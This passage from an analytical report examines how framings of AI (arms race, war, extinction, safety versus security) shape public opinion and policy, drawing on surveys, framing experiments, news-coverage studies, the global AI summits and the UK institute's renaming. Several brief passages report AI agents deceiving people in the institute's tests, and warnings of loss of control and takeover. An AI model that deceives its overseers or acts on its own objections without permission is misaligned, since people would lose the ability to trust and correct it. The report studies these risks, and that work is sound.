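- The nationalist message called for more government investment to keep America ahead. It quoted a leaked memo in which a national security official compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
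- The war-risk message warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military systems they could not control. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common humanity message gave the same warning, word for word, but quoted Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation and thought good management could make it benefit the world.

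Everyone then rated two policy statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

Between 46% and 51% of each group agreed with each statement. People's views on military investment barely predicted their views on cooperation (the correlation was −0.05), although politicians often present the two policies as alternatives. Among people who had read the war-risk message, the correlation was −0.12, which suggests that slightly more of them saw a conflict between the two.

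Only the war-risk message had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe write that it decreased agreement with military investment by 27%, but their appendix shows that the share who agreed fell from 49% to 46%, while the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%. The 27% seems to be a relative fall in the average score. They scored answers from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement, and without the "don't know" answers the average fell from about 0.62 to 0.43, or 31%. Counting each "don't know" as an average answer gives 27%. As with the gap between women's and men's ratings of AI, the percentage depends on how researchers number the answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same fall would have been about 5%.

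Even this small effect could be partly luck. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons with the control group. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one would pass the usual test of statistical significance. The common humanity message contained the same warning but had no clear effect, which is also a little suspicious. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war explains the difference.

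The experiment cannot show how the phrase "arms race" affects readers, because every group, including the controls, first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning. If that sentence made people more willing to spend money on military AI, it did so in all four groups, so comparing them would not reveal the effect. The sentence may also explain why the nationalist message had so little effect, since its readers had already seen the most alarming part. To isolate the effect of the phrase, researchers would need another group that read only that both countries were spending billions on AI.

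### War and race as metaphors for climate change

*Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2017) tested the word "race" in writing about climate change rather than AI. Participants read a short article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions, which described a war against climate change, a race against it, or "the issue of climate change". According to The Conversation, there were 3,000 participants and the articles were identical except for the metaphor.

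People who read about a war saw more urgency and risk than those who read about a race, and said they were more willing to change their behaviour, for example by saving energy. Those who read the plain version tended to fall in between. So the race version did not alarm people more than the plain one, and may have alarmed them slightly less.

*The climate battle in America* (Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz, 2025), a later experiment, tested war metaphors on Democrats and Republicans. It found that the metaphors made both groups more anxious, especially Republicans, but Democrats were more likely to change their attitudes and become willing to act.

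These results suggest that a single metaphor can change how urgent AI seems, and that "war" and "race" should not be treated as one military frame. They cannot show which AI policies people would then support. In a race against climate change, everybody is on the same side and going faster means cutting emissions sooner. Someone who feels more urgency about AI might want to build more powerful systems sooner to beat a rival country such as China, or stop building them to avoid a disaster.

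### The distraction argument

The most common objection to extinction messages is that they distract from other problems with AI. In a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *AI and the falling sky* argues that existential risk makes headlines and so draws attention away from questions such as who benefits from AI and who bears its risks. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee said that exaggerated, apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. But the committee did not dismiss catastrophe altogether, noting that dangerous capabilities might spread quickly without warning.

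Swoboda and colleagues count the distraction argument among the three most popular objections to talk of existential risk from AI. It has four premises:

1. Limits: people and institutions can pay attention to only so many problems.
2. Attraction: talk of extinction attracts attention.
3. Displacement: much of that attention would otherwise have gone to AI's present harms.
4. Cost: losing this attention does more damage than the talk of extinction prevents.

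Few people would dispute the first two. Displacement is much less certain, because attention to extinction could be drawn from unrelated topics. A newspaper might drop a story about house prices to print one about AI takeover, and a reader drawn in by the takeover story might go on to read an article about biased hiring software.

How much would be lost by moving attention from extinction to present concerns depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which no study of attention can settle. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* tries to avoid this problem by arguing that work on present concerns, such as the military misuse of AI, also reduces the longer-term danger. If so, little would be lost by the move. But the overlap also works in the other direction, since independent testing demanded by people who fear extinction may also expose models that discriminate.

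### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested displacement in three experiments on 10,800 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each person took part in only one experiment. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

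Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, or how much impact they would have. In the June experiment, they rated all three.

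The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If they also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of AI's present harms | Change after extinction headlines, first test | Change in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
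| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes were increases, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. The exception, the fall in rated impact in May, narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. Given the published June figures, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. The evidence for the increases is also weak, since only the one from February stayed significant after the correction. The safest conclusion is that the headlines left people about as worried about present harms as before.

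This is good evidence against displacement in individuals, at least just after they have read a few headlines. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, which have to divide limited time. A participant could give every risk a 10, but a parliamentary committee that spends eight of its 12 yearly hearings on extinction has four left for everything else, even if every member still considers discrimination just as serious as before. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes in the first two experiments, which forces a choice, but they base their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. Testing the distraction argument properly for institutions would require records of hearings, budgets and front pages.

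Another weakness of the ratings is that some people seem to have been expressing a general feeling about AI. People in the June experiment rated the potential impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms and of benefits, which is strange if they were imagining the end of humanity.

### When people read a whole article

Longer messages may have larger effects. In another American experiment, from May 2024, about 3,000 people read a one-sentence definition of AI, either alone or followed by a mock news article of roughly 400 words. One article promised better health care, safer streets and personalised teaching. The other covered the same topics but warned of serious errors, surveillance and pupils who never learn to write.

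Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether AI would be good or bad for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. Compared with people who read only the definition, those who read the optimistic article rated AI 0.40 points higher on average, and those who read the pessimistic one rated it 0.80 points lower. The pessimistic article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the optimistic one did not reduce it.

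The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they set no minimum time for the control group, which read only the definition. The remaining article readers may therefore have been more patient or interested than the control group. Comparing the two article groups with each other largely avoids this problem and still gives a gap of 1.2 points.

An earlier experiment by other researchers used single-sentence messages and found much smaller effects. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no message, 59% among those who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and 55% among those who read that it could end humanity. The length of the messages may explain the difference, though the questions also differed. The long articles combined so many arguments that it is impossible to tell which ones worked. The pessimistic article focused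 on everyday harms, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a long warning about extinction. In each experiment, people also read only one side, whereas in ordinary life they would soon encounter opposing views.

### How Americans can want both to win and to have stricter rules

Polls seem to show both that Americans want to win the AI race and that they would rather have strict rules. Four recent polls asked about these goals in different ways. They are reported in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026); Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), which cites a Gallup survey; Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026); and Napolitan News Service (2026).

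| Poll | What people had to weigh | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important it is for the US to lead, with no cost mentioned | 43% extremely or very important, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| Gallup, September 2025, cited by Public Citizen | Rules for safety and data security, against slower development | 80% would keep the rules |
| Change Research, April 2026, reported by Swartz | Stricter rules, against potentially losing the lead to China | A majority preferred stricter rules |
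| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | The risk of limited regulation, against the risk that strict regulation lets a country like China lead | 43% saw limited regulation as the bigger risk, 33% strict regulation |

In a March 2025 Change Research survey, a majority wanted America to keep its lead in AI, and a majority also preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive. These answers can be consistent, because people who say that leading is important have not said what they would give up for it. Suppose that, of 100 voters, 30 care most about beating China, 55 want to beat China but care more about safety, and 15 care only about safety. Then 85 will say that leading matters, but 70 will choose stricter rules if asked to pick between the two.

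Poll totals also depend on which answers are combined. A journalist could report Pew's 43% as 77% by including people who answered "somewhat important." RAND's majority for American leadership likewise depends on which answers are counted as support.

The polls that mention a downside to regulation present it as uncertain. In April, voters accepted "potentially" ceding the lead, but the headline on Swartz's article omits "potentially". A voter who doubts that safety tests would help China can choose them without expecting to lose anything. The polls therefore show that most voters don't consider the warning about China reason enough to reject regulation, but they don't show that most would accept actually falling behind.

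Mentioning China may still make a difference. Respondents overwhelmingly supported rules when the tradeoff was slower development, but were much more evenly divided when the tradeoff was China taking the lead. But Gallup and Napolitan surveyed different people six months apart and asked about different things. To measure the effect of mentioning China, a pollster would have to ask two random groups the same question, naming China in only one version.

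### Changing the alternative

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows that support for a ban can depend heavily on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about banning data centres in their area. The ban was chosen by 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but by 38% when the alternative was data centres with safety and security standards and help for displaced workers. The wording of the ban was the same in both cases.

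The same poll is a rough test of whether national security language is the best way to win over Republicans. Among Republican voters, 65% supported federal national security testing of the most capable models and 72% supported mandatory safety testing before release. Among Democrats, the figures were 56% and 72%. The safety proposal was more popular in both parties, and the security proposal divided them more. The proposals differed in policy as well as wording, so the comparison is only suggestive. What persuades Republican voters also may not persuade a Republican administration.

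Naming a politician may matter more to public opinion than naming a threat. In a May 2026 poll, Fox News (2026) found that about six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI regulation instead of coordinating with other countries. In the same month, ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), a survey of Republican voters for an advocacy group, found that 77% would support President Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China. Trust in Trump is an obvious explanation for the difference, though a specific agreement could also appeal to people who dislike coordination in general.

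Many of these polls have sponsors with a stake in the results. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports on one commissioned by a campaign of musicians, actors and writers. The headline implies more than the result can support. If, hypothetically, 80% of people want guardrails and 60% want to be ahead of China, guardrails are more popular, but this does not show which goal people would give up if they had to choose.

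### Choosing between whole policies

A conjoint experiment measures such choices more directly. Participants choose between pairs of invented policies whose features vary at random, and researchers work out how much each feature affects the choice. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each policy favoured innovation or safety, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

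Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it favoured safety over innovation. That was about four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference for safety was about as strong for AI in warfare as for AI at work or in policing. People supported international rules more for warfare than for the other two areas.

The preference for safety was weakest in China and India, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. People in five countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese participants preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Enthusiasm for international regulation was therefore lowest in the two countries whose governments would have to agree on a slowdown.

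Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who saw AI as riskier cared more about safety. The experiment did not randomly assign warnings, so it can't show whether warnings make people choose safer policies. People who already prefer safety may notice more risks. Participants were also weighing safety against innovation in general, and someone willing to give up some innovation might still refuse to fall behind a rival.

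### Gendered frames

None of the experiments reported here tested a gendered frame. Their messages varied the danger, the metaphor or the policy, but none presented caution as feminine, winning as manly, or AI as a servant or a mother. Zhang and Dafoe's experiment named two speakers, Musk and Hawking, both men, so it cannot show whether people respond differently to the same warning from a woman.

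## Which risks and futures news and policy take up

Records of what newspapers printed and governments discussed show choices that survey ratings can hide, but they give much less evidence of why people made those choices.

### Competition in the press, 2012 to 2020

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran two studies of AI frames in the news before chatbots became popular. The first, *Mainframes*, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by the news agency Reuters and two specialist publications, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. The researchers looked for any description of AI as a race between two or more countries or companies, including phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". They noted whether each article used this competition frame to explain events, used it to call for change,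 or criticised it.

The number of articles using the competition frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most of these articles used the frame to explain events. The Americans most often linked to calls for change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

For the second study, CSET searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 in the LexisNexis database and compared four frames: competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Competition was the most common, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. The killer robots frame was almost as common as competition in 2015 but was the rarest of the four by 2020.

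More than 95% of the articles used none of these frames, and many were financial reports. If the split in 2020 was typical and few articles used two frames, fewer than one article in 40 described AI as a competition. The competition frame could still have been influential if those were the articles politicians read, but a count of articles cannot show that.

Specialist foreign policy outlets became more varied over the period, while general newspapers converged on competition. CSET suggests that more confrontational language among specialists between 2012 and 2015 may have encouraged the wider public to see AI as a contest. The timing is consistent with this, but events could explain both changes. The 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons warned of an arms race, so it could have encouraged both the competition and killer robots frames. China's plan to lead the world in AI appeared in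 2017, too late to explain the peak in such language among specialists but early enough to influence general newspapers.

### AI's harms in the news of 27 countries

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles published online in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to pick out 16,312 articles that reported harm from AI and to sort the harms by type. One article could count under several types.

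| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in 13.0% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk, so extinction did not dominate coverage of AI's harms. The distraction argument could still be correct, since discrimination might have received more coverage without the attention to extinction.

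The researchers checked GPT-4o's sorting against 1,060 summaries that they had labelled by hand and found that it had put 14.6% in a plainly wrong category. They also dropped six of their 12 broad categories, including one about the structure of power, because the model handled them badly. The results therefore include no figure for coverage of AI companies' power, one of the critics' main concerns.

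In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) also studied news from six countries, using different categories, and found 12,385 articles reporting harm. Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles, 37.3% of the American ones and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. The share of articles covering misuse by malicious actors ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. The two studies used the same news database and months, so their samples probably overlap and neither independently confirms the other.

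Right-wing and left-wing American outlets often covered different concerns within the same risk category. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% from left-wing ones. But the left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, while the right-wing ones complained that Gemini had portrayed the founding fathers as people of colour, so the higher percentage does not necessarily mean that the right worried more about what the left calls bias. On the safety of AI systems, right-wing outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control, and left-wing ones about chatbots with weak guardrails. The researchers did not count these examples, and only about 460 of the articles came from right-wing outlets.

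Both samples leave out most paywalled articles. They also end in October 2024, before Trump returned to office and before the agent incidents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to which AI risks the news covers now.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The official agenda changed faster than the technology's dangers. Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* lists the four global summits held so far.

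| Summit | Countries taking part | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 28 | Managing AI's risks |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 27 | Safe, innovative and inclusive AI |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | More than 100 | Inclusive AI |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 | Adoption and economic development |

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes this as a move away from safety as the organising frame, and attributes it to many countries' desire to benefit from AI and their fear of being shut out. The guest list supports this explanation. If all 28 governments at Bletchley still put safety first in New Delhi, and the 60 newcomers put access to AI first, the share putting safety first would have fallen from 100% to 32% without any government changing its mind.

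The host also mattered. The New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India opened it to 300,000 people and used it to display its own AI industry. A government that wants to impress young engineers has good reason to choose "impact" over "safety" for the title, regardless of which framings of AI its officials have read.

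The American election explains less than it first seems to. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement three weeks after Trump took office, but the same administration signed the New Delhi declaration a year later. That declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The summit's focus on adoption also suited American officials, who had come to promote exports of American chips and models.

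The change of emphasis may therefore have brought in a major power but sacrificed binding promises. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticizes the declaration for having no way to hold anyone accountable. Safety was still a topic. The declaration calls secure and trustworthy AI "foundational", and Yoshua Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report* at the summit.

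### From safety to security in London

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also quoted Kyle saying that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected what the staff had always done and that other parts of the department dealt with bias.

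Critics saw a bigger change. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) described the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a turn towards military uses. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* noted that "safety" had also covered misinformation and AI's effects on society.

The AI Security Institute's later work mostly supports what Kyle said about loss of control. In March 2025 the institute set out its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control, and in 2026 it was still testing whether AI agents would deceive people. However, the crime team and the defence partnership were new, and the government had publicly ruled out a focus on bias.

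SC Magazine UK links the new name to the change of government, but Labour had been in office for seven months by then. Trump had taken office only 25 days earlier, and Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* notes that Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement. A wish to please Washington fits the dates better than the change of government does, but so far the dates are the only evidence for it.

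Lobbying may also have influenced the new name. The press release announced both the name and a partnership with Anthropic, and quoted the company's chief executive. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked how the government had checked for conflicts of interest before letting Matt Clifford remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a senior job at Anthropic. Both cases show that Anthropic had close ties to government, but not that it asked for the word "security".

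The institute has since become a model for others. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering rules similar to Britain's for vetting AI models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The simpler explanation is alarm over Anthropic's hacking model Mythos, announced the month before, though the word "security" may have made testing easier for Republicans to accept.

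### Futures that are easy or hard to imagine

A frame can also influence policy by making some futures easier to picture than others.

| Future | Frame behind it | Easy to picture | Hard to picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victory | Race | One country in front, with more chips and faster permits | A system that does not obey the winner |
| Deterrence | Weapon | Threats, red lines and sabotage | A disaster that no enemy intended |
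| Moratorium | Hazard | A halt to training | What would allow training to resume |
| Joint international project | Common danger | Shared tests and inspectors | Rivals trusting each other with the result |
| Many modest systems under local control | Public service | A clinic or school that runs its own model | Protection from a dangerous system built elsewhere |

These are inferences from what each frame includes and leaves out. Researchers could test them by having people read an article that frames AI as either a race or a hazard, then list every AI policy they can think of. If readers of the race article listed fewer treaties than readers of the hazard article, the race frame would have narrowed what came to mind, even if opinions of treaties stayed the same.

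Victory has an advantage over a moratorium as a story because its ending is obvious. Supporters of a halt can partly make up for this by saying what evidence would allow the halt to end. Others avoid the word "halt". Darren Jones, a former British minister, has called for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence" and said it would not be a ban on innovation, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

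Scientists have already done some of the work that a joint project would need. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes human oversight and "interruptibility" among its principles for AI systems. Its steering committee included Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Andrew Yao. But it is far harder to agree on who may build a system than on whether people should be able to interrupt it.

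Governments can also combine these futures. In New Delhi, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios offered other countries American technology as a way to gain "strategic autonomy". The offer sounds like local control, but it also fits David Sacks's definition of victory as a world that runs on American technology. For example, a clinic in Kenya could run its own model but still depend on chips that Washington can cut off.

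### Critics of the superintelligence story

Some critics argue that the definition of AGI already narrows which futures get discussed. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, show that competing definitions contain choices about what is worth building. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which gives little weight to looking after a parent at home. Proposed tests would also lead laboratories to build very different machines. Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, co-wrote a proposal to test whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within months, while the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested asking it to make coffee in an ordinary American home.

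They also object that most definitions treat intelligence as a property of a single agent, although people solve many problems together. The economist Glen Weyl goes further, arguing in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. His argument is a useful reminder of what groups can do, but it mostly redefines the word, which would not make a machine that escaped human control any less dangerous.

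Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people AI will affect to help decide what to build, though not through a referendum on every question. They cite a study of forestry groups in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but many groups allowed only one member per household, usually a man, and met when women had work to do at home. Excluding women made the groups less effective as well as less fair.

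The same argument works well for AI in hospitals and offices, where patients and clerks see failures that developers miss, but less well for predicting loss of control, because nobody has experienced it. Still, as Chauncey Starr argued about nuclear power, the public can decide how much risk to accept even when experts have to estimate it.

*Unsocial Intelligence* also questions whether an intelligent machine should simply pursue the goals it is given, and imagines one that could dissent. A machine that openly objected to a bad instruction could be valuable, but one that acted on its objections without permission would be doing what safety researchers worry about.

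O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities in Cork, makes a more political case in the December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calling the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". O'Sullivan argues that companies escape ordinary rules by warning of a terrible danger and presenting themselves as the only people fit to handle it, while governments neglect warehouse workers whose every movement is tracked by an algorithm. O'Sullivan points to other ways of organising AI that already exist, such as Indigenous groups in Canada and New Zealand that govern their own data, and unions that bargain for the right to audit workplace software.

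He is right that the warnings can serve the companies that give them. His claim that attention has moved to speculative dangers fits the record less well, since existential risk appeared in only 7% of the news articles about AI's harms. The British institute's remit supports the claim better, because bias was left to other officials. Comparing the institute's budget with those officials' budgets would show how closely the government's priorities match his description.

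Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) adds in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about AGI concern a future so distant and undefined that nobody can check them. This is a fair criticism of vague promises, but not of Paul Christiano's warning of a takeover within three years, which people will be able to check by the end of 2029.

Officials who do not sell AI grew more concerned about loss of control in 2026. Faisal reports that the AI Security Institute's directors, in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. They added that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice its human researchers' pay, excluding shares. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,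 calls for global action* (2026) also quotes the institute's view that existing safety methods have "significant limitations".

O'Sullivan could reply that officials have absorbed the industry's story, and he notes that some members of the institute's predecessor had links to effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to existential risk. Their worry alone is therefore weak evidence against him. Their reasons are stronger evidence, because the institute has run its own tests and seen agents deceive people, and those results don't depend on who first told the story.

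The two sides disagree more about motives than about remedies. O'Sullivan would consider requiring developers to demonstrate safety before release and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. Burnham asks for less in the proposed compact.

### Separating causes from coincidences

If a new framing changes policy, it should appear before the resulting budget or bill. Burnham's speech of 30 November 2026 came after the Budget had already put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The speech therefore cannot have caused that spending, though earlier warnings could have.

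The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions probably led the government to promise an amendment to its cyber security bill, committing it to review whether the new rules should cover government services. The attack had shown that a department was vulnerable, which was enough reason to promise a review. Framing may have influenced whether ministers described the attack as an AI problem or as a failure to maintain computers.

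Trump's order on model reviews comes closer to showing that a frame affected policy, because he cited the race with China before signing a version with a shorter review period. But companies could have objected to the longer period in private, and China could have been just the public explanation. Drafts and meeting records could show which argument persuaded officials.

A comparison with a government that kept its old wording would also help. Suppose tests related to crime and cyberattacks rose from 40% to 60% of the British institute's work after it changed its name, and from 40% to 55% over the same period at Singapore's institute, which still has "safety" in its name. Most of the British increase would then probably have come from models getting better at hacking. The new name might account for the other five percentage points, if the two institutes would otherwise have changed in the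 same way.

Researchers would also need to count cases where the wording changed but little else did. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under Trump, but in March 2026 it was still convening the international network of safety institutes. A study that collected only name changes followed by new policies would miss such cases and overstate how much framing affects policy.
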